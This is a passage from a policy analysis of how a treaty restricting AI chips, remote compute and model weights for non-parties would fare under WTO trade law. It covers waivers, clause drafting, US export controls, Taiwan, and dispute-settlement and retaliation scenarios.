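Asking for a waiver can also look like an admission that the ban would otherwise be illegal. WTO members addressed this in the 2003 decision by stating that it did not prejudge whether the measures were lawful without the waiver, including under the exceptions. An AI waiver should contain the same statement, because its parties will need those exceptions if the waiver lapses.

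### Could an AI treaty get a waiver?

Article IX:3 of the WTO's founding agreement allows members to waive an obligation "in exceptional circumstances". They first have up to 90 days to reach consensus, which exists if no member present formally objects. If that fails, three-fourths of all members can grant the waiver in a vote. The WTO had 166 members at the end of 2024, so a waiver would need 125 votes. Being absent has the same effect as voting against, so 42 members could defeat the request by staying away.

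In practice, State N could probably block the waiver alone, because members hardly ever vote. According to Naidu's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), Australia maintains that the existing rules already permit a vote when consensus fails, while India, the African Group and others want to keep consensus as it is. In its *EU Submission on WTO Reform* (2026), the European Union blames paralysis on the habit of treating consensus as unanimity, and counts only two multilateral agreements in 30 years. A country that supports the AI treaty might still oppose a vote on the treaty's waiver because it fears being outvoted later on something else.

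The parties would also have to justify the request under the WTO's *Understanding in Respect of Waivers of Obligations*, which applies to the GATT. They would have to describe the measures they propose and their policy objectives, and explain why they cannot achieve those objectives without breaking GATT rules. A party that had publicly claimed that Article XX already permitted the ban would need to word this explanation carefully. If members granted the waiver, they would set an end date and, if it lasted more than a year, review it annually. Seven waivers were up for review in December 2024, including one for US trade preferences for African countries.

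A single waiver could cover all three parts of the sample clause, because members can waive obligations under the GATS and TRIPS as well as the GATT. A 2011 waiver, for example, lets members favour service suppliers from the poorest countries. The AI treaty's parties would want their waiver to name GATS Article II as well as the three GATT articles.

The diamond waiver was easier to get than an AI waiver would be. Participants in the Kimberley Process controlled nearly all the trade, the Security Council had backed the scheme, and few governments wanted to defend conflict diamonds. AI chips, by contrast, matter to almost every economy. State N would have more allies if many countries stayed outside the treaty, or if others suspected that the parties would later demand more. It might bargain best by offering to join a consensus in return for an equivalence exemption or a guaranteed supply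 of chips for hospitals and universities.

With a waiver, State N could still argue that a party had gone beyond the waiver's terms, or bring a non-violation complaint.

### Agreed interpretations and amendments

Members could instead adopt an authoritative interpretation, which has no end date and binds all members. Under Article IX:2, three-fourths of the members must approve it, on a recommendation from the council that oversees the agreement in question. The United States' *US Further Perspective on WTO Reform* (2026) calls for one on the security exceptions. But members have never adopted one, according to the article *Arrested Norm Development*.

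Members may not use an interpretation to bypass the amendment rules. They could probably agree that a danger from frontier AI counts as a danger to "human life" under Article XX(b), because this would explain an existing phrase. State N could still challenge the ban as arbitrary under the chapeau. A decision that Article XI:1 does not apply to bans required by an AI treaty would protect the sample clause better, but it would in effect amend the rule, and Naidu expects that members could challenge such an interpretation.

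WTO members can also agree on an interpretation less formally. In *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the Appellate Body treated a decision that ministers had adopted by consensus in 2001 as a later agreement on what the treaty meant, although they had not followed the procedure for an authoritative interpretation. An AI declaration adopted by consensus could likewise influence a panel, but State N could block its adoption by objecting.

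An amendment would change the text itself. If members cannot reach consensus on proposing one, a two-thirds majority can propose it. A change to the most-favoured-nation rule in the GATT, the GATS or TRIPS takes effect only when every member accepts it. Changes to GATT Articles XI, XIII, XX or XXI that alter members' rights need acceptance by two-thirds of members and bind only those that accept them, so State N could keep its existing rights by not accepting the change. Members could in theory decide by a three-fourths majority that any member that does not accept such a change must leave the WTO or get permission to stay, but it is hard to imagine them doing so over chips.

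Amendments are slow too. WTO members adopted an amendment to TRIPS on access to medicines in December 2005, but it did not take effect until January 2017, and then only for members that had accepted it.

| Route | Majority needed | Who could block it | Would it protect the sample clause against State N? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Consensus, or three-fourths of members | In practice any member; in a vote, 42 of 166 | Yes, until it expires |
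| Authoritative interpretation | Three-fourths of members | In practice probably any member; in a vote, 42 of 166 | Partly, if it only clarifies an exception |
| Amendment of GATT Articles XI, XIII, XX or XXI | Two-thirds to propose it and two-thirds to accept it | 56 of 166 | Only if State N accepts it |
| Amendment of the most-favoured-nation rule | Two-thirds to propose it and all members to accept it | Any member, including State N | Not on its own, because Article XI:1 would still prohibit the ban |

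## Drafting the clause for chips, computing services and models

Any WTO member can probably block a waiver, so the drafters of an AI treaty need a clause that a party could defend under the exceptions. They could borrow trade terms from several published proposals. Recent American export controls are more useful for practical details, because officials have had to define the chips, measure the computing power and identify the customers.

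### Trade terms in proposed AI treaties

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and put every sizeable cluster of AI chips under inspection. The treaty draft published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same trade terms, which Article VI of the agreement sets out as follows:

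| Item | Sale to a party | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China. The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory keeps producing chips. A state could also join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave.

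Non-parties could still rent chips located in a party's territory, where inspectors would watch for forbidden training runs. Scher and colleagues mention, as further steps "if need be", a ban on remote access to chips and a ban on access to models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The sample clause is therefore stricter than their draft on remote compute, but it omits chip-making equipment, which is probably a mistake.

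A presumption of denial leaves officials some discretion, but Article VI does not specify when they should approve a sale. Article I of the draft allows only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, so a non-party gets no credit for excellent controls. Neither Article VI nor its commentary discusses WTO law. The precedents cited there are arms treaties and export control arrangements, such as the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc.

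Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that complied with international safeguards could import state-of-the-art chips. An International AI Agency would set the safeguards and check that countries' rules on frontier AI met them. The agreement would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity, then add records of who held the chip, random audits and security features built into the hardware. Belfield introduces the agreement as a non-proliferation treaty that builds on existing chip export controls, and does not raise WTO rules in that discussion.

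This would be easier to defend than a membership test, because a panel could compare what each country does. But Belfield expects the agency to grow out of co-operation among allied governments. If those governments settled the safeguards before inviting anyone else, State N could complain, as the Asian shrimp exporters did, that nobody had seriously negotiated with it.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify whole jurisdictions. States could refuse to sell AI hardware to uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to import goods from them if AI was used in the supply chain. The import ban would be much harder to defend than a chip ban, because producers now use AI to some extent in making many products, most of which have nothing to do with dangerous training runs.

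### American controls as models of scope

Since January 2025 the United States has tried four ways of deciding who may have chips, computing power or models. None implements a treaty, but each has wording that treaty drafters could copy or avoid.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered advanced chips and the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes three tiers of access: eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under an arms embargo got almost nothing, and everyone else faced caps on imported computing power.

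Two details of the rule are worth keeping. Chips sold under an ordinary licence counted against the host country's allocation, but according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company with the right authorisation had its own allocation, so a trustworthy company could be treated better than its country. According to JD Supra, a legal publishing site, recipients in certain sales also had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside the top tier, even by renting out access to them.

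The tiers are a bad model for a treaty. Allies objected to being placed in the middle tier, and a panel would struggle to see how being a close ally of the United States makes a country's data centres safer. The US government stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

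In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security eased restrictions on chip sales to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

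These safeguards would suit an AI treaty, but some of the rule's other conditions would be dangerous in a WTO case. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. An official of the Bureau of Industry and Security said when announcing the rule that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". State N's lawyers would argue that these conditions reserve supplies for domestic industry, as China's limits on raw materials seemed to do.

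**The June 2026 restriction on models.** On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign national. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government published no criteria and at first exempted no allies. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and by 30 June it had lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

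The sample clause could cause similar confusion because it bans supply "to non-parties" without defining the term. It might cover a citizen of State N who works in a party's territory, or a party's own company with an office in State N.

American officials took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule on remote compute as a way to stop this.

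Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre serving certain customers on a large scale. These customers are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau is taking comments until January 2027, so the details may change.

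### Membership or compliance as the trigger

Membership is the easier test to apply, because a customs officer can check a list of parties and nobody has to judge foreign laws. This test also gives outsiders the strongest reason to join, because they can get chips only by joining.

Compliance is the better legal test, for the reasons Fletcher and the 1987 experts gave about CFCs. It also fits the treaty's purpose better, since a careless party is more dangerous than a careful non-party. The main drawback is that somebody has to assess each country. Some governments would also accept inspections and get their chips without ever ratifying, which would leave the treaty with less money and political support.

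The drafters could combine the two by requiring compliance from everyone and treating membership as evidence of it. A party would count as compliant until inspectors found otherwise, because it has already agreed to let them in. A non-party would first have to invite inspectors in. This still treats non-parties differently, but the difference rests on what the parties can check. Under this rule, parties caught cheating would also lose their supplies, which the sample clause does not provide for.

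### Ban, licence or certificate

Article XI:1 of the GATT prohibits both bans and licences, so the choice between them makes little difference to whether the clause breaches it. The choice matters a good deal once a party has to justify the breach, because a flat ban stops harmless sales along with dangerous ones. A licensing system lets the party explain each refusal. This helps with the necessity test under Article XX(b) and with Svetlicinii and Su's purpose test for military goods, which applies to each shipment.

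End-use certificates restrict trade least, but a chip's use is easy to change after delivery, so they would work better with some means of checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach that might suit State N's hospitals and banks. Technicians would group chips into sets, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each set but very slow connections to the outside. The chips could still run a language model for ordinary users but could not efficiently take part in a large training run spread over many sets. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access.

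State N would raise this option as a less restrictive alternative to a ban. The parties would do better to put it in the treaty and refuse sales only to buyers who reject it.

A sensible division, similar to the three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, would be:

- a certificate for small quantities of chips;
- a licence, with inspection, for larger clusters;
- a ban on chip-making equipment and model weights for any country without equivalent controls, because inspectors cannot take back a leaked model, and a country that has its own factories no longer needs anyone's permission to obtain chips.

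### Which chips, services and models to cover

Scher and colleagues define "advanced computer chips" as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better. This includes processors for phones and many other ordinary products, and non-parties would need authorisation to buy any of these chips. Their definition of AI chips is narrower. It covers chips designed mainly for AI work and leaves the details to an annex. The narrower definition is much safer under trade law, because each harmless product on the list weakens the claim that the ban is necessary. The American numerical limits on processing power and memory speed are more precise, but manufacturers can design chips to fall just below them.

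It might be better to control clusters than single chips. Under the draft agreement, any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft requires approval for a training run, and about two years to perform 10^24, the level at which it bans training runs. A university in State N could therefore buy 16 chips without much danger. The treaty would still need to limit the total going to each country, since a thousand companies could otherwise each buy 16 chips and pool them. It could perhaps do this with allocations like those in the three-tier rule.

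The threshold for remote compute has to match the treaty's limit on training. On Scher and colleagues' figures, the 758 H100s that the American rule allows could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 15 days. That threshold may suit American policy towards China, but it would be far too high for a treaty that banned runs of that size.

The drafters also have to decide whom to regulate. The American rule controls a service by restricting exports of the chips that provide it. If a treaty did the same, a non-party that hosted data centres could complain under the GATT, where the law favours it. If the treaty instead required cloud companies in the parties' territory to monitor large customers and cut off forbidden runs, a complaint would fall under the GATS, where customers in State N have much weaker claims. A party needs to restrict the chips themselves only when they are going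 to data centres in non-parties, which its own law may not reach. The treaty should also state that "supply" includes renting out access, because American regulators held for years that "export" did not.

Customers can easily disguise their location online, so for remote compute it makes sense to look at the customer's headquarters and ultimate owner, as the November rule does. Location matters more for physical chips. A citizen of State N who works for a laboratory in a party's territory should not count as a non-party, because the laboratory already has to obey the treaty. Anthropic's experience in June also shows how disruptive a nationality test can be.

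For models, the clause should cover only weights that the developer has not published. Anyone can download published weights, so a ban on supplying them to State N would contribute almost nothing to safety. When customers use a model through an API instead of holding the weights, the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. Leaving API access open would give State N's businesses most of the benefits of frontier AI, and would help the party answer the charge that it wants to keep those benefits for itself. A model that was dangerous even through a monitored API would justify a separate restriction, but it should probably also apply to customers in the parties' own territory.

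### Who judges equivalence

Each party, a meeting of all the parties, or a technical body could make the decision. Letting each party decide for itself would be quick, but a chip-exporting party could approve its best customers without proper scrutiny. De Anzizu makes this criticism of the Basel exemption. A decision by all the parties, as in the Montreal Protocol, carries more authority, but it may take a year and depend on politics. A technical body's decision would be the most credible in a WTO case.

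The draft agreement has such a body, but each member of the Executive Council can veto its decisions. China or the United States could therefore refuse State N for reasons unrelated to AI. Large powers are unlikely to give up control entirely, but they might accept an emergency power to suspend supplies if each suspension lapses unless the technical body confirms it. Similarly, the draft already lets the body's director-general change certain technical limits at once, but the changes last only thirty days unless the Council approves them.

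State N should also know in advance what it has to prove. Scher and Thiergart suggest what this might involve. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Operators could keep records of what the chips did, and inspectors could check the records by repeating a sample of the work. Chips that report their own location would make this easier, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods they describe need years of development, but that physical inspections can often replace them. This matters because an exemption that depended on technology nobody could yet buy would look like a sham.

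A refusal should come with written reasons and a chance to correct the problem, and State N should be able to appeal to people who did not make the first decision, ideally none of them from a chip-exporting country. The treaty should also let a single company qualify when its government does not, as the United States eventually did for shrimp boats that used the right nets. A cloud company in State N might invite inspectors even if its government had refused to, provided local law allowed it.

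### Phase-in and help with joining

Non-parties need time to adapt, and they should all get the same amount. The HFC ban gives governments more than sixteen years, which would be far too long for AI. The draft agreement gives its parties 120 days to move their chip clusters into declared facilities, so it would be hard to justify giving non-parties less. A year might be reasonable for a government that has to pass a law and train inspectors.

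But a long notice period would let State N stockpile chips, which is easier than stockpiling a chemical that gets used up. The parties could limit sales during that year to the volume of the year before. This limit would also breach Article XI:1, but it would be easier to defend than a sudden ban or than allowing a buying spree that defeated the treaty's purpose. The treaty should state the ban's start date, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did for Schedule 2 chemicals, so that no later vote is needed.

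Many countries that wanted to join would find the technical requirements difficult. Belfield's agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI as well as enforce safeguards, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The treaty could also pay for inspections and for training local regulators, as the Multilateral Fund paid for substitutes for CFCs. It should offer some of this help before ratification. If State N is refused an exemption because it has no qualified inspectors, a panel will ask what the parties did to help.

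### Matching limits at home and a savings clause

The sample clause does not limit what the parties do with their own chips, which is its worst omission after the lack of an exemption. The draft agreement shows how to fix this. Its parties would accept the same ceiling on training runs they want to impose on the rest of the world. They would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country, and wait for approval. A party with these rules could tell a panel that it restricts State N's access for the same reason it restricts its own companies.

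The domestic limits should begin no later than the export restriction. National laws implementing the treaty should also omit conditions on domestic supply like those in the January 2026 rule, because one party's protectionism could weaken the legal defence of all the others.

A savings clause would attract governments that worry about trade law, but it would also give State N an easy argument. A clause putting the treaty above WTO rules would bind only the parties. The treaty should probably include neither. It could instead require each party to apply the trade restrictions without arbitrary discrimination, and commit the parties not to sue one another over them and to seek a waiver together.

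### Taiwan

Taiwan is a problem for the sample clause as both a seller and a buyer. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. If Taiwan is a non-party, the treaty does not forbid it to sell those chips to State N, and a ban without Taiwan would achieve very little. The clause would also forbid the parties to supply Taiwan with finished chips. If the ban also covered equipment, TSMC would lose access to the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the parties would soon run short of chips.

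American law offers a partial remedy, because it already covers many chips made abroad with American technology. The United States could use it to stop TSMC from supplying State N, but the treaty would then depend on one government's willingness to enforce its own rules.

The simplest solution would be to open the treaty to separate customs territories, as the WTO does. China might refuse this in a security treaty, and an AI treaty without China would be much weaker. Scher and colleagues propose an alternative based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It also admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and accept the same inspections as the parties.

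An arrangement on inspections would not by itself let the parties trade with Taiwan. The clause would also have to treat a territory that accepts the treaty's obligations through such an arrangement as a party. In return, Taiwan would need to promise to restrict its own exports to State N. The parties should settle these terms before the treaty takes effect and record them in an annex. If they left the Executive Council to decide later, China could veto the decision, and Taiwan would still be treated as a non-party, as it was over CFCs in 1992.

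The same route to exemption should be open to any non-party that accepts the same inspections. Otherwise State N could point out that the parties had exempted a non-party whose chips they needed and refused another whose chips they did not need.

### A weak and a strong version of the clause

A negotiator who wanted to soften the sample clause quickly might propose this:

> **Weak version.** Parties shall refuse licences to supply advanced AI chips, remote compute or frontier model weights to non-parties, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise.

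This version would probably fail on the same grounds as the original, even though its licences and exceptions make it seem more flexible. Officials still refuse by default, and the Council can turn down a well-run State N without giving a reason.

> **Strong version.** Parties may supply listed AI chips, large-scale remote compute and unpublished frontier model weights only to states and customs territories that apply this treaty's training limits and accept its inspections, whether or not they are parties. The technical body shall decide each application within 90 days, using published criteria, and shall give its reasons. Applicants may appeal. Monitored civilian supply below the limits in the annex shall remain open to all.

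| Change | Legal test it answers |
|---|---|
| Conduct replaces membership as the trigger, for parties and non-parties alike | Chapeau of GATT Article XX: no arbitrary discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail |
| Customs territories can qualify | Chapeau: a WTO member that cannot join still has a route to equal treatment |
| Parties must obey the same training limits | Article XX(b): a material contribution to protecting life. Chapeau: no disguised restriction on trade |
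| Published criteria, a deadline, reasons and an appeal | Chapeau: fair procedure, as in the *Shrimp* case. GATT Article X: publication and fair administration |
| Monitored civilian supply continues | Article XX(b) and GATS Article XIV(b): no reasonable alternative that restricts trade less |
| Only listed chips and unpublished weights | Article XX(b): the ban covers only items whose restriction reduces the danger |

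None of these changes would make the trade restriction consistent with Article XI:1, so a party would still have to justify it under Article XX(b). The strong version also puts less pressure on State N to join, since State N can get chips by accepting the limits and the inspectors without ratifying the treaty. If State N stops dangerous training runs and lets inspectors confirm it, the treaty has achieved most of its purpose, though some governments will see the arrangement as a loophole.

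## What happens if a non-party complains or retaliates

State N could still challenge the strong version of the clause at the WTO. On paper, a complaint takes about two and a half years to reach authorised retaliation, but it can take twice as long, and a complaint against the United States may never get that far. A country that controls something the parties need may prefer to cut off supplies at once, as China has done with metals used to make chips.

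### A complaint under the WTO timetable

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets these limits:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before State N can ask for a panel, or 20 if the case is urgent |
| Setting up a panel | At the latest, the second meeting at which State N's request is on the agenda |
| Panel report | Normally six months, and no more than nine after members set up the panel |
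| Adoption of the report, or appeal | 60 days after members receive the report |
| Appeal | Normally 60 days, and no more than 90 |
| Time to comply | Up to about 15 months after adoption, if an arbitrator has to decide |
| Retaliation | Authorised within 30 days of the compliance deadline, or within about 60 if the amount goes to arbitration |

WTO members run this process as the Dispute Settlement Body. They normally decide by consensus, which lets any one member block a decision. But setting up a panel, adopting a report or authorising retaliation goes ahead unless every member present agrees to stop it. A defendant can therefore delay a panel by only one meeting. The United States delayed Brazil's request for a panel this way on 24 November 2026, in a dispute over American import duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United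 States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the United States can't block the panel.

State N could argue that its case is urgent because chips go out of date within a few years. But panels often miss their deadlines, and the rules set no penalty for this. Indonesia waited about four years for the panel report on EU palm oil limits. EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) records that by March 2026 Indonesia had asked for permission to retaliate and the EU had objected. Such an objection normally sends the matter to arbitration, and the complaining country has to wait for the result. At that pace, many of the chips State N wanted would be obsolete before it could retaliate.

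If State N won, the panel would recommend that the party bring its law into line with the GATT. The party might change how it applies the ban without lifting it, as the United States did with its ban on shrimp imports. If it missed the deadline for complying, it would have to negotiate over compensation, such as lower tariffs, but it would not have to agree to any. If there was no deal within 20 days, State N could ask for permission to retaliate. State N would receive nothing under this process for the chips it could not buy during the case.

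### The empty Appellate Body

Appointments to the Appellate Body need an ordinary consensus, so one country can block them. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported the hundredth American refusal in September 2026. The 102nd came on 24 November, when Colombia presented the proposal on behalf of 132 members. The body should have seven members, but the last remaining member's term ended in 2020, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

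The United States says the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that governments never agreed to, and counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. METI, the Japanese trade ministry, lists more specific American objections, including that the body missed its 90-day deadline and claimed its reports should be treated as precedent. The objection about precedent is a problem for an AI treaty, because a party defending a chip ban would rely heavily on the *Shrimp* reports. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years.

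A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, even though there is nobody to hear the appeal. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Members may not adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over, so the report has no legal force and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

The United States made such an appeal in February 2026. A panel had ruled in January that some American tax credits for using domestic content broke WTO rules (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reported both the appeal and the 95th American refusal to allow appointments to the Appellate Body.

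### Which party should State N sue?

Some WTO members agreed in 2020 to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on a WTO rule that lets members settle disputes by arbitration if both sides agree. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal, and their award is binding. The winner can then seek compliance and retaliation through the usual WTO procedures. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The membership figure counts the EU's member states separately.

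China, Japan, Britain and the EU take part in the MPIA. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (March 2026) does not list the United States, South Korea or Taiwan as participants. State N would also have to join, which any WTO member can do.

If State N sued Japan or the EU, it could therefore get a binding result. But Japanese and Dutch companies matter more for chip-making equipment, which the sample clause doesn't cover, than for finished AI chips. The leading AI chips come mostly from American designers and Taiwanese factories, and the United States could appeal into the void. So State N's legal remedy is most reliable against the parties whose bans would harm it least. China is an exception because it makes AI chips and takes part in the arrangement.

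A win against Japan would still embarrass the other parties, because their laws would carry out the same treaty clause. But it would let State N retaliate only against Japan, and only for the sales Japan had blocked.

The lack of a working Appellate Body can also hurt a party that wins. Unless both sides have joined the interim arrangement, State N could appeal the ruling and leave the party without binding confirmation that its ban was lawful.

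A panel report can still be useful in negotiations. China and Türkiye have asked WTO members more than once to postpone adopting a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles while the two countries look for a settlement. Members started 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, so governments evidently still see some value in filing complaints.

### How much retaliation State N could get

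Suppose State N would have bought 50,000 chips a year from one party at $30,000 each, so the ban blocks $1.5 billion of trade a year. Retaliation must be equivalent to the damage from the breach, so State N would probably begin by asking for the right to restrict the same amount of its trade with that party. If two parties had each supplied half the chips, State N would have to win two cases, worth $750 million a year each.

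The party would dispute the amount. Arbitrators usually estimate how much more the complaining country would have sold if the defendant had obeyed the rules. This works for an import ban, which costs the complaining country's exporters their revenue. Under an export ban, State N's buyers still have their $1.5 billion, and it is the party's own chip companies that have lost the sales. No WTO arbitrator seems to have priced an export ban. They could choose among several measures, which give quite different answers (the extra assumptions are also invented):

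| Measure of State N's loss | Assumption | Annual amount |
|---|---|---|
| All blocked sales | The party could not lawfully have refused any of them | $1.5 billion |
| Sales that a lawful measure would have allowed | The party could have refused 10,000 chips | $1.2 billion |
| Extra cost of substitutes | Equal computing power costs $40,000 per chip elsewhere | $500 million |
| Lost profit | Each chip would have earned $10,000 a year after all costs | $500 million in year one, $1.5 billion in year three |

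Lost profit rises each year because chips last for several years, so the missing ones add up. By the third year, State N would be short 150,000 chips. This measure comes closest to the real harm if State N can't get chips anywhere else, but it is the most speculative, since nobody knows what its AI industry would have earned.

If State N can buy elsewhere, the extra cost is probably the fairest measure. But it is awkward for the party to propose, because the party defended the ban under Article XX(b) as a way to prevent dangerous training, and the ban does little to prevent it if State N can easily replace the chips. Arbitrators might well prefer the value of blocked sales simply because they could estimate it from past customs data.

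### What a small importer could do with the right

The usual form of retaliation is a high tariff on the other country's goods. Suppose State N imports $600 million of other goods a year from the party. Even if it blocked all of them, it would use only 40 per cent of a $1.5 billion right to retaliate, and its own consumers would have to pay more or go without.

State N must first consider retaliating through trade in goods. If that is not practicable or effective, and the circumstances are serious enough, it can ask to suspend its obligations under the agreements on services or intellectual property. It might then let local companies copy the party's software without paying. After the gambling case, Antigua won a right of this kind worth $21 million a year, but it seems never to have used it. A small country may not want to become known for copying, particularly if it hopes to attract foreign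 technology companies.

State N might have a better option if it exports something the party needs. It can ask to suspend any WTO obligation to the party, including its duty under Article XI:1 not to ban exports. Suppose it sells the party $50 million a year of a metal that chip factories can't easily replace. Stopping those sales would use only a thirtieth of its $1.5 billion retaliation right, but could do far more than $50 million of damage. The arbitrators compare the amount of retaliation with the loss and may not judge what kind of obligation State N suspends. They would still have to decide how to value the metal.

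State N might be able to apply some pressure without the WTO's permission. The WTO's moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions has lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. State N could therefore tax software downloads from abroad, as long as it taxed all WTO members alike and kept its commitments on trade in services.

### A complaint that doesn't need a breach

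If a panel found the ban lawful, for example under the security exception, State N could still bring a non-violation complaint, arguing that the ban had impaired benefits it was entitled to expect. State N would have to justify the claim in detail.

If State N won, the party would have "no obligation to withdraw the measure". The panel would recommend a mutually satisfactory adjustment, which could include compensation. Either side could ask an arbitrator to estimate the loss, but any settlement the arbitrator suggested would not bind them. The party might keep the ban but cut its tariffs on State N's exports or guarantee chips for State N's hospitals.

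State N would have difficulty showing what it was entitled to expect. In a typical case, a country promises to lower a tariff on a product and then undoes the benefit by subsidising its own producers. The party has made no similar promise to sell chips. State N could rely on the general ban on export restrictions, but the party would reply that governments have controlled exports of strategic technology since the 1940s, so another control could hardly come as a surprise. These complaints have rarely succeeded, and this one would probably fail too, though it could still be a useful basis for a settlement.

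### Why nobody has tested these clauses

No GATT or WTO panel seems to have ruled on a treaty's ban on trade with non-parties. Governments seldom explain why they have not sued, so their reasons have to be inferred from which countries were outside each treaty and what those countries stood to lose.

One reason for the lack of complaints today is that few countries remain outside the Montreal Protocol and CITES. In the early 1990s, many countries were still outside the Montreal Protocol when its trade bans took effect, but a complaint offered them little. Until the WTO replaced the old system in 1995, a country that lost a case could block the report. The small number of non-parties also doesn't explain why the United States, which is still outside the Basel Convention, has not sued.

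Exemptions explain the American case better, because the United States can trade waste with Basel parties under separate agreements and so has little to complain about. Non-parties to the other treaties could also keep trading under the Montreal exemption, with comparable documents under CITES, or with end-use certificates for Schedule 3 chemicals. These exemptions often left the countries most able to bring a case with little need for one.

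Egypt and Israel probably didn't complain about the restrictions on Schedule 2 chemicals because they had little at stake. South Korea had more at stake, since the Montreal Protocol put its electronics exports at risk. It joined the protocol instead of suing because complying was affordable and a lawsuit would have been slow and uncertain.

A non-party may also hold back from complaining because it fears the ruling. Losing would help establish that such bans are lawful, and if it won, other countries could use the ruling against its own export controls. Jaffe argues that governments have deliberately left the law on security export controls vague. He expects that a decision either way in DS615, China's case against American chip controls, would push the United States or China further from the WTO. China's delay in asking for a panel fits his explanation, but China may also have seen no point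 in winning a report that the United States could block by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

Most of these reasons would not apply to AI chips if a large economy stayed outside the treaty. A single outsider could bring a case, and one that wanted a million chips a year would lose $30 billion of purchases annually at the example's price. An exemption would satisfy a government that accepted the training limits and inspectors, but not one that had stayed out to train frontier models. Such a government would also give up far more by joining than Korea did by abandoning CFCs.

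A large economy might still avoid taking a case all the way to a panel, for fear of a bad ruling or because the loser could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body. But it could still file a case to put its objections on record, as China did in 2022, and then look for leverage elsewhere.

### China's mineral controls

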